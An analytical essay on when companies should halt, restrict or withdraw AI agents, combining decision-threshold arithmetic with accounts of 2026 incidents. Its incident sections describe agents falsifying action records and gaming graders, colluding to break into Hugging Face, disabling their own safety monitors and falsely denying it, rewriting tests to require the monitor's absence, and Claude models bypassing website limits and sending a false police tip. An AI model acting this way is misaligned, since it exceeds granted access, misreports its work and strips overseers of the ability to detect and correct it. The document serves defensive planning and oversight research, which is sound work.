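Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews a rule that Pauker and Kassirer proposed almost 50 years earlier. The rule is easy to apply to agents.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent has bad intent. Wrongly stopping a sound agent costs *C*. Stopping a bad one averts harm *H*, after subtracting the disruption that the stop itself causes. If the company stops the agent, its expected loss from being wrong is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it lets the agent run, the expected loss is *pH*. Stopping is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

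*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a bad agent would cost the company $1 million, and any stop costs $10,000 in late payments and staff time. Then *C* is $10,000, *H* is $990,000, and the threshold is 1 per cent.

The invoice agent's monitor is right in 0.9 per cent of its alarms. The probability of bad intent is lower, since some harmful actions are mistakes. Even at 0.9 per cent, stopping the agent has an expected loss of about $9,900 and letting it run about $8,800, so one alarm does not quite justify a stop.

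Now suppose a second, independent check examines each flagged action, catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Of the 9 true alarms it keeps 8.1 on average, and of the 1,000 false ones it keeps 10. The share of the remaining alarms that are right is

8.1 / (8.1 + 10) ≈ 45 per cent.

That is far above the threshold, so the company should stop the agent, even though more than half of the stops it makes on this evidence will be mistakes. On these figures, ten wrong stops cost $100,000, while eight correct ones prevent about $8 million in losses.

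Managers will often be unable to put a number on *H*. For such cases, Nixon and colleagues rearrange the rule so that the probability *p* gives the ratio of costs at which acting becomes worthwhile, (1 − *p*)/*p*. At 0.9 per cent, failing to stop a bad agent would have to be about 111 times as costly as stopping a sound one. At 45 per cent it would have to be only 1.2 times as costly, which a manager can usually judge without a detailed calculation.

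The jump from 0.9 to 45 per cent shrinks quickly if the same harmless actions tend to fool both monitors:

| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 100 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.8% |

If the second monitor repeats every false alarm, the company is slightly worse off than with one monitor, because the only alarm the second one dismisses is a true one. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a stop is still justified as long as the second monitor repeats no more than about 80 per cent of the first one's false alarms. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the limit is about 7 per cent. Overlap therefore matters most for expensive stops. The company can measure the overlap by running the second monitor on past alarms that turned out to be false. If one monitor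 raises two alarms about similar payments, the team should count them as little more than one.

The company should base *H* on the most the agent could take before somebody checked, which may be far more than the $4,000 of an average payment. An agent with bad intent can wait until it has access to something valuable, so the probability and the stakes are linked. *The threshold model revisited*, a later paper on the medical rule, separates such cases from those where the two are independent.

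### Steps short of a full stop

The company can respond to an alarm in several ways besides shutting the agent down. It can hold a single action, cut the agent's permissions, require a person's approval for certain actions, pause the agent, or withdraw every copy of the model. These responses have different drawbacks, so each needs its own threshold for how much suspicion justifies it.

If an audit takes 20 minutes and costs $20 in staff time, holding a $4,000 payment for audit is worthwhile when the chance that it is bad exceeds 0.5 per cent. The 0.9 per cent alarm therefore justifies holding the payment but not stopping the agent. Auditing all 1,009 alarms in a month would take about 336 hours, or roughly two full-time staff. OpenAI similarly advises developers to treat the safety alerts it sends them as concerns to investigate.

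The middle steps matter because they change when a pause makes sense. Suppose that requiring approval for every payment costs $2,000 while the team investigates, and cuts what a bad agent could take from $1 million to $100,000 (not to zero, because reviewers miss things). The expected costs, including the disruption, are:

| Response | After one alarm (0.9%) | After two independent alarms (45%) |
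|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run | $8,900 | $448,000 |
| Require approval for payments | $2,900 | $47,000 |
| Pause the agent | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The approval step is the cheapest choice after one alarm, and a pause is the cheapest after two. A pause costs $8,000 more than the approval step and prevents at most another $100,000 in losses, so it is worthwhile only when the probability that the agent is untrustworthy exceeds 8 per cent. A company whose only tool is a kill switch would have to stop its agent at 1 per cent, and would make many more wrongful stops.

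Responses short of a pause, such as lowering a payment limit, can reveal to a scheming agent that it is under suspicion, and it may then behave well until the restrictions end. These responses also depend on the safeguards still working. If an agent that may be scheming has tampered with its monitor or its permissions, the company can't rely on a lower limit to contain it and should pause it at once.

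### Withdrawing every copy of a model

Jared Phipps, a co-founder of JetStream Security, objects to broad shutdowns in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. He compares them to closing a whole assembly plant because one machine had a problem. He says a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop, running up costs, than carrying out a grand attack. He is right that an agent in a loop doesn't justify a broad shutdown, and the company should isolate and restart it.

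The comparison fails if the fault may lie in the machine's design. US regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX 8 and 9 in March 2019, including aircraft that had flown without trouble, because they all shared a design. Suspicion about a model's aims applies to every agent built on it for the same reason.

Suppose the company runs 20 agents on one model, each able to do $1 million of damage. If withdrawing the model costs $200,000, or $10,000 an agent, the threshold is still 1 per cent, because the cost and the potential harm have grown in proportion. But the cost usually grows faster than the harm, because the agents can't take over some of each other's work when all 20 are down. If the withdrawal costs $2 million, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A fallback that cuts the cost to $400,000 lowers the threshold to 2 per cent, so a company with a good fallback can act on weaker evidence.

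Developers have withdrawn whole models. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after incidents in which it worked around its restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee acknowledging that the pause came "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI later cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). Withdrawing a model is least disruptive before launch, when no customer depends on it.

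A partial withdrawal is also possible. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model in development had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. According to Perez, it paused the activities that did not meet its tightened security rules and confined the model to isolated test environments while development continued. OpenAI was worried about what the model could do, regardless of its aims, but the same response would suit doubts about intent.

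On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. The order concerned a way to bypass the models' safeguards and had nothing to do with their aims. But a company that had built its agents on one of the models lost access to it, just as it would have if the model had been withdrawn over suspicion about its aims. This suggests planning for a fallback that can last about three weeks.

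The company first needs a list of which agents run on which model, including agents built into software it has bought. Withdrawing a model can disrupt services that nobody thought of as AI. IT Brew notes that it may be unclear whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to order the withdrawal. The contract should specify this in advance.

The company then needs another way to do the urgent work. An earlier version of the same model is the easiest substitute, but it may have the same aims. Another developer's model is better if the company has already tested it on the job, though it is also untrusted and should start with narrow permissions. Conventional software can pay any invoice that exactly matches a purchase order. If that covers 7,000 of the 10,000 monthly payments and people need ten minutes for each of the other 3,000, they will need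 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff. A company that has laid off its whole accounts department will struggle to find them in a day.

### Preserving evidence and restarting

How a company stops an agent affects what the company can learn afterwards. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that "proving afterward what it did" is part of the hard problem. Perez points out that cutting the power to a machine can corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct events. Deleting the agent may destroy its notes. It is better to block the agent's actions and credentials first, then copy the evidence to storage it cannot reach, and then shut it down.

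The team should keep the agent's instructions, the documents it read, its stored notes and tool calls, the monitor's scores, and the exact versions of the model and the harness. It should also record the stop itself. MuleSoft advertises a log of who intervened, when, how widely, and what the intervention affected. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if someone alters an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

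With these records, the team can recreate the situation in a test copy and run it a hundred times. If the agent removes its monitor only when the instructions mention sending no messages, a misreading is the likelier explanation, but if it does so whatever the instructions, the case for a deeper problem is stronger. The company needs access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have since replaced. Of the proposals in Perez's survey, only the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after a government-ordered stop.

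After fixing a bug, the team can replay last month's payments, check that the duplicates are gone and turn the agent back on. A clean test is much weaker evidence if the team suspects the agent of scheming, because the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being watched.

A clean test can reduce suspicion of a bug far more than suspicion of scheming. Nixon and colleagues describe the rule for updating probabilities in terms of odds. The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by how much likelier the result is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose a team thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that its agent has a problem, which is odds of about 0.82. It runs the agent under supervision for a month and finds nothing wrong. Assume that a sound agent would always pass. If the suspected problem is a bug that would show itself in 95 months out of 100,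 the clean month multiplies the odds by 0.05, and the probability falls to about 4 per cent. If the problem is a scheming model that would misbehave under supervision in only 5 months out of 100, the clean month multiplies the odds by 0.95, and the probability falls to about 44 per cent.

So the company has to make a restart acceptable mostly by limiting what the agent can do. If keeping the agent off for another month would cost $10,000, and the probability of bad intent remains at 43 per cent, running it is worthwhile only if the most it could cost the company in that month is below about $23,000. The team might let it prepare payments for people to release, but deny it access to suppliers' bank details. If even that is too risky, the company should use a different model.

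The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models ended with the simpler kind of test. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Someone could test the classifier by trying the bypass again.

For its restart in 2026, OpenAI had to address doubts about the model's general behaviour. It built new tests from the incidents, monitored whole sequences of actions and tried to improve the model's alignment. It reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is better evidence than a month without incidents, because the tests recreate situations in which the model had actually misbehaved, but they cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody caught. Mowshowitz praises the pause but doubts that the fixes are enough. He finds it hard to believe that the model merely "forgot" that it should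 not escape its test environment, and warns that patching each failure as it appears lets the underlying problem grow. Neither side can settle this from the model's behaviour alone, which is a good reason to write down the conditions for a restart before anyone is impatient to restart.

### The case against stopping too easily

Check Point, an Israeli security company, argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. It says a business must stop an agent automatically and at once if an attacker has hijacked it. But according to the Finnish electronics site ETN, Check Point considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its task too persistently. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it uses the wrong tool, deletes files or fetches data it has no permission to see. Stopping it also stops its useful work, perhaps halfway through a software migration or a customer's request. People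 will also look for ways round security tools that interrupt them too often.

Check Point's alternative is steering, in which software compares each action the agent plans with its assigned task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and suggests a safe way to continue. If the invoice agent tries to pay an account number it found in an email, the software could block the payment and direct the agent to use the account on file or ask a member of staff. In Check Point's own research tests, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security. Check Point has not shown the same results for a commercial product.

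*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks where each piece of data in an agent's work came from, checks it against written policies as the agent runs, and sends the agent specific feedback when the agent breaks a policy. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than they did with no defence.

Check Point's case for steering is stronger when the agent is merely overzealous. Such an agent is trying to finish its task, so giving it a safe way to do so removes the problem. A scheming model may have a goal that it can't reach by any safe route. Steering would still block the forbidden action, but the agent would keep running, and the feedback would show it exactly where the limits are. The tests measured attacks by outsiders, so they provide little evidence about this case. A company can steer by default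 but count the blocked actions, and treat a series of them, or a single attempt to disable a safeguard, as evidence for pausing the agent.

A more practical objection is that stopping an agent can leave transactions half-finished. If a stop comes after the bank has accepted a payment but before the harness records it, whoever takes over may pay the invoice again. Abrupt halts are more dangerous in chemical plants, where they can release heat and pressure that the running process was controlling. US law therefore requires that even a court-ordered halt to dangerous work allow for a "safe and orderly" cessation, as Perez notes. An agent's harness can likewise complete or cancel the current transaction before it stops. Under the adversarial assumption, the harness should do this without the agent's help, since a scheming agent could use a grace period to finish what it was doing.

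Strangers can cause wrongful stops as well. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which someone changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent checked the user ID in the shared channel and was not fooled, but in a new private channel it accepted the false name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrative access. The proposed remedy is to put the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, though *Agents of Chaos* calls this a partial fix.

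A more thorough remedy is to send stop orders to the harness and have it check the sender's credentials, so that an impostor cannot talk the agent into shutting down. Most of the damage in the test came from deleting files and giving away access, neither of which a stop should involve. A stranger might still trigger a false alarm by sending an invoice that looks like an attack, and one expert told IT Brew that monitors can become targets too. An alarm from a single outside document should therefore hold the payments connected with that document but not, by itself, shut down the whole fleet.

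Making stops hard to trigger can also be dangerous. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make people fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. After a refinery fire in 2012, California adopted a compromise under which any oil refinery employee can recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. A company could go a little further with its agents and let anyone in the finance team hold payments for half an hour, while only a few named people can pause the agent or withdraw the model.

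## Have real agents behaved in ways the ordinary assumption misses?

Deciding who may stop an agent helps little if nobody notices that it needs stopping. In several incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the company took days or months to notice what its agents had done. Some of the agents worked together when they should have been separate, some left false records, and some weakened controls that should have been out of their reach. A company making the ordinary assumption does not plan for any of this behaviour. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has concluded that any of these agents was scheming.

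### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to break in using only that flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

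The counts of agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the transcripts of their work.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June, a security alarm during an earlier run of the same test led its responders to agents that were already passing messages through a shared software store. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and the next day responders found that agents had obtained administrator access to it. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the incident response leaders did not understand what the messages meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and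 agents set up a new message board the following day.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. OpenAI investigated only after another alarm on 19 July, about agents in its own systems. It connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

OpenAI then needed more than a week to complete the shutdown. It ended the tests, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A company that buys its models from a supplier would probably find it even harder to locate every copy.

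The attack most clearly contradicted the premise that copies fail independently. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a single internal research model. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many of the agents' tasks also seem to have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. This ordinary, shared fault gave many agents a reason to cheat at the same time, and the board let each of them use what the others had discovered.

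Some records were also false. METR found that an agent had tampered with the record of its own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases METR noticed were small trials aimed at the program the agents believed would grade their work. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless they describe different logs or runs.

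The agents could also reach controls. They regained administrator rights over the software store, and on 19 July they extended their access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An agent with such rights could in principle interfere with an attempt to stop it.

None of the agents warned a person. METR searched the transcripts for agents that had considered it and found between three and six. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to private data. A company that hopes its agents will report one another would at least have to make reporting part of their job and give them a channel for it.

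OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full capabilities. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the harness and instructions it uses for its products could reduce by more than a factor of 100 the models' tendency to break into infrastructure. A customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. But OpenAI chose those experiments after it knew what had gone wrong, so they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

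### How cheating spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents shared a model and a set of impossible tasks, so the incident can't show how much the messages alone contributed. But METR's account of the falsified records suggests that the messages mattered. At least three agents seem to have worked out separately how to falsify their records, and their methods did not spread widely. On 9 July another agent posted a ready-made version on the board, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had tampered with their records. METR is not sure why the earlier methods did not spread, but one possibility is that nobody had packaged them for others to use.

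In a hypothetical case, each of the company's 20 agents has a 2 per cent chance of cheating if it works alone, and a 40 per cent chance if it sees another agent get away with it. If the agents can't see one another's work, the chance that three or more will cheat is less than 1 per cent. If one cheats and all the others see it get away with it, about 8 of the other 19 will follow on average.

These percentages are invented, and a company would have to measure its own agents to get real ones. Still, when the team catches one agent cheating, it should find out which others have read that agent's work and which run on the same model.

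### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 6 October, an OpenAI agent removed its monitor and then denied having done so. Three days earlier, another agent had silenced security alerts. Each was doing routine programming on a model the public could already use. These cases are closer to a company's everyday use of agents than a test of hacking ability is.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an agent that had its safety monitor's alerts turned off. On 3 October, a researcher asked the agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, to turn staff feedback from Slack, a workplace messaging service, into test tasks, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor held up the job, the agent first concluded that the ban on posting did not cover safety alerts. Its sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then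 changed its mind and ordered the alerts turned off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

The second agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, was copying part of a program. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. It passed the work to a sub-agent with a looser instruction, and both agents then read that instruction as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. A programmer who ran the tests afterwards could have seen them all pass, even though the monitor was missing.

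In these cases the agents could change a control on their own work, and one of them gave a false report about it. In the first case, the sub-agent correctly objected and then did as it was told, which shows that a second opinion is worth little when the agent giving it takes orders from the agent it is supposed to check.

OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). But neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team.

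OpenAI already required a program called Auto-Review to check all internal work of this kind and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, but it evidently let these changes through. OpenAI has since given Auto-Review specific instructions about the monitor, and plans to automatically end any job that lacks the required monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new work with monitoring turned off.

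### Claude on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. One model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and used a flaw in the university's server to complete its calculations. Another twice accessed public data that normally costs money. In these cases, the assumption that the agent would stay within the limits of its tools was wrong.

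Other cases look like ordinary mistakes. Someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in an online form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. An invoice agent could pay a supplier twice in much the same way, without having a hidden aim.

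Haiku also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, written as if by a witness. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, under instructions that barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the agent was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The department's systems marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the crime centre. Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

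Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also tested new blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and the tools blocked all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That test covers only known cases, and a persistent agent will probably find new ways around the safeguards.

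Some more serious incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July began with an ordinary human error. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, The Next Web reports. According to Anthropic, the models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day, but the earliest incident it had found by then dated from April.

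In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside parties installed it, and the model used it to enter a real security company's systems. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic remains more concerned about this case than the others because of how far the model went. Although the configuration mistake gave the model real targets, it doesn't settle whether the model should have realised they were real.

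Anthropic has since built an automatic stop for such situations. Anthropic says that when a program detects a model trying to escape its test environment, or finds that the model has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The program acts on suspicion and does not wait for harm.

### Persistence, learned cheating or scheming

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to cheating that the models had learned in training and to their persistence. One agent in training had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that such cheating had increased during the training runs behind the attack. Persistence made matters worse because agents with more time to reason were more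 likely to probe their surroundings and find the message board.

METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
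| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. Overall, it thinks the agents were trying mainly to understand the scoring program so they could fool it, and less to steal answers.

Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task because the results might help the others, which a simple wish for a high score does not explain. One wrote that it should "obey collective". OpenAI believes this readiness to cooperate grew out of training in which agents worked together through an official tool. If so, the agents learned a useful behavior in training and then applied it where nobody wanted it.

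METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from humans, which makes scheming a less natural explanation. But they knew they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

Part of the disagreement is about where cheating ends and scheming begins. An agent that falsifies a record to pass a test is already covertly pursuing something its operator would reject. The investigators found no aim beyond passing the tests and helping other agents pass them. But an agent that has learned to cheat will try to deceive whatever it thinks is grading its work. In ExploitGym that was a program, and in a finance department it could be the manager who reads the monthly figures.

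The October monitoring cases are harder to classify. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's suggestion that they may be "benign" over-persistence. Silencing the alerts helped a stalled job finish, and leaving out the monitor made the copied code match the original, so both actions served the task. According to Mynavi News, the agent replied that it had not deleted the monitor that was in operation. This denial did not serve the task, because the work was already done. It could be read charitably as a statement about the old code, but OpenAI treats it as false.

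OpenAI is developing tests to find out whether the models fail to see why monitoring matters or tend to evade monitoring specifically. It plans to run pairs of tests, restart agents from the same point many times and examine the activity inside the models. If agents dropped a safety monitor more readily than an equally inconvenient part with no safety role, persistence alone would not explain the difference. OpenAI says it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation".

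Most of these judgements about motive rely on what the models wrote while reasoning, and that evidence is weaker for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that take an expert about half an hour. It could also deliberately keep incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and seemed more likely to do so when it suspected someone was watching.

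Persistence and learned cheating therefore explain most of what the investigators saw, without assuming a lasting hidden aim. They explain the false denial least well, and it came from the model whose written reasoning is least reliable as evidence.

### Which cases come to light

A model that schemed successfully would not appear in any of these reports. Suppose 100 careless agents and 100 careful ones each cause an incident, and monitoring catches 90 per cent of the careless agents' incidents but only 10 per cent of the careful ones'. The company would learn of 100 incidents, only 10 of them caused by careful agents, although careful agents caused half the total. One would therefore expect a record of mostly clumsy misbehaviour whether models never scheme or some scheme well. Published cases also cannot give a rate, for much the same reason that Perez's incident statistics could not show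 how often people stop a harmful system.

METR's investigators had the same difficulty and could not rule out that they had missed subtler tampering. They had too many transcripts to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. Those agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and in one case they did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious.

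Companies also decide what outsiders may examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, and in practice to the last week of that period. This excluded the message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's remit also excluded judging whether OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. METR also says it knew, while negotiating the wording, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

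A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, and a law requiring companies to let it in after serious incidents if they do not volunteer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Anthropic has since commissioned METR to investigate its models more broadly, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

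## When does a company need the adversarial assumption?

OpenAI and Anthropic built the models in the 2026 incidents and could search the records of what the models did, yet some of the behaviour remains unexplained. A company that buys its models is much less likely to find out whether one is scheming, but it can work out how much damage its agent could do if the model were scheming. It needs the adversarial assumption for actions that could cause a loss it cannot absorb. For the rest of the agent's work, the ordinary assumption and the usual defences against outsiders are enough.

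### Five questions about an agent

Five questions settle most cases:

1. Can the agent complete a large or irreversible effect before anyone else has to make a decision?
2. Can it reach its own permissions, logs or monitors?
3. Do the developer's published evaluations show that the model can deceive people or recognise oversight?
4. Do many copies of the agent share one model?
5. Does any check on the agent rely on that same model?

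OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. Suppose the invoice agent can change suppliers' bank details and needs no approval until the accounts close at the end of the month. Its maximum completed effect is to send a month of payments, or $40 million, to accounts it chooses. If an employee has to phone the supplier before new details take effect, the agent can pay only accounts already on file. It could still send suppliers money they are not owed, but the company could recover most of that. A company loses little by wrongly making the ordinary assumption when the maximum completed effect is small.

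Limits and logs protect the company only if the agent cannot change them. Staff should log in with the agent's credentials and try to change each setting and log, because the design documents may be out of date. They should also test the agent's tools in combination. According to OpenAI, for example, a shell (a tool for running commands on a computer) can bypass higher-level controls if it also has unrestricted network access. Staff should repeat these tests after updates, because an update may let a read-only connector change records.

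The developer's evaluations matter because a clean trial period is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. These evaluations measure what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do, but the ability alone weakens the trial. Most strong models now have some of this ability. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. The question therefore mainly separates strong models from small or old ones. If a developer publishes no such results, the company should assume the answer is yes.

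Copies matter because they can fail together. Suppose 20 agents can each do $50,000 of damage, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that three or more fail in the same month is about 1 in 1,000, so the company could reasonably plan for a loss of $100,000. If they share an aim, or one learns from another how to cheat, the company should plan for a loss of $1 million, because all 20 could fail at once.

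A check that runs on the agent's own model may fail when the agent does. If a copy of the model has to approve every payment above $10,000, the company should calculate its possible loss as though the copy would approve every one. The copy may still catch ordinary mistakes, so the company can keep it.

To combine the answers, the company estimates the most damage one copy of the agent could complete if every setting it can reach were at its loosest and every check by the same model were off, then adds this up across all copies. If the company could absorb that loss, it can make the ordinary assumption about even the strongest model. If it could not, and the model may be able to deceive, it needs safeguards that would hold against a scheming model, but only for the actions that make the total so large. A weak model with the same permissions still needs strict limits, because a bug or a fraudster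 could cause much of the same damage.

### Three deployments

The answers differ a good deal between an agent that drafts replies to customers, the invoice agent, and a fleet of 200 coding agents that can change the systems a company runs on:

| | Support drafts | Invoice agent | Coding fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect before another decision | No, because staff send each reply | Yes, up to a month of payments | Yes, including outages and deleted data |
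| Reach over its own controls | None, if it can only write drafts | Possible, if it can edit the harness's settings | Likely, because the controls are also code |
| Evidence that the model can deceive | Likely for a strong model | Likely for a strong model | Likely for a strong model |
| Many copies of one model | Perhaps, but each does little | Few | 200 |
| Checks by the same model | None needed | Depends on the monitor the company chose | Common, when agents review each other's code |
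| Assumption that fits | Ordinary | Adversarial for large payments, bank details and settings | Adversarial for anything that can reach live systems |

Say the support agent drafts 500 replies a day. Staff would need about four hours to read them at half a minute each, compared with about 42 hours to write them at five minutes each. They will sometimes approve a bad draft out of habit, but a bad reply usually requires only an apology or a small refund.

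Customer data is the greater worry. OpenAI discusses a similar agent and points out that approving a message before it is sent does not undo the agent's access to a sensitive record or stop the data from leaving by other routes. A customer's message could also contain hidden instructions. The company should therefore let the agent open only the records of the customer who wrote, and give it no web or email tool. This takes perhaps a few days of engineering and adds no delay. Some drafts will be worse because the agent cannot see answers in other customers' cases. The company does not need a second model to watch for scheming.

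The company would need the adversarial assumption if the agent could send replies and grant refunds of $50 without approval, because it could then give away $25,000 a day. A fixed limit of $1,000 a day on all refunds, enforced by the payment system, would make the ordinary assumption reasonable again.

For the invoice agent, suppose 60 suppliers change their bank details each month and 100 payments exceed $50,000. The company adds three safeguards, with staff time at $60 an hour:

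| Safeguard | Hours a month | Cost a month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the supplier before accepting new bank details (15 minutes each) | 15 | $900 | A day or two for those suppliers |
| Hold and audit every payment above $50,000 (20 minutes each) | 33 | $2,000 | Up to a working day |
| Audit 300 other payments at random (20 minutes each) | 100 | $6,000 | Until the audit ends, for the payments chosen |

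The phone calls would also have stopped the fraudster who collected $84,000 in a month, so they pay for themselves even if models never scheme. The random audits mostly find ordinary faults. The main expenses that depend on the adversarial assumption are the hold on large payments and a monitor that runs on a different model. The monitor might cost a cent or two per payment.

The phone calls and the hold together cost about $35,000 a year. If they prevented a loss of $40 million, they would be worth the money at a yearly chance of scheming of about 1 in 1,150 or higher. If they prevented only half that loss, the threshold would be about 1 in 575. Nobody can estimate the chance of scheming that precisely, but a manager only needs to judge whether it is clearly below those figures. Little work is lost, because the agent still prepares every payment, though it can no longer settle queries about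 bank details by itself.

The coding fleet is the hardest case of the three. OpenAI's guide describes a coding agent fixing a bug in a private code repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software component and turn off a security test. The agent may follow them, but it can only propose a change, and the repository's rules block the unsafe parts, so the damage never reaches live systems. The same restrictions would also limit what a scheming model could do.

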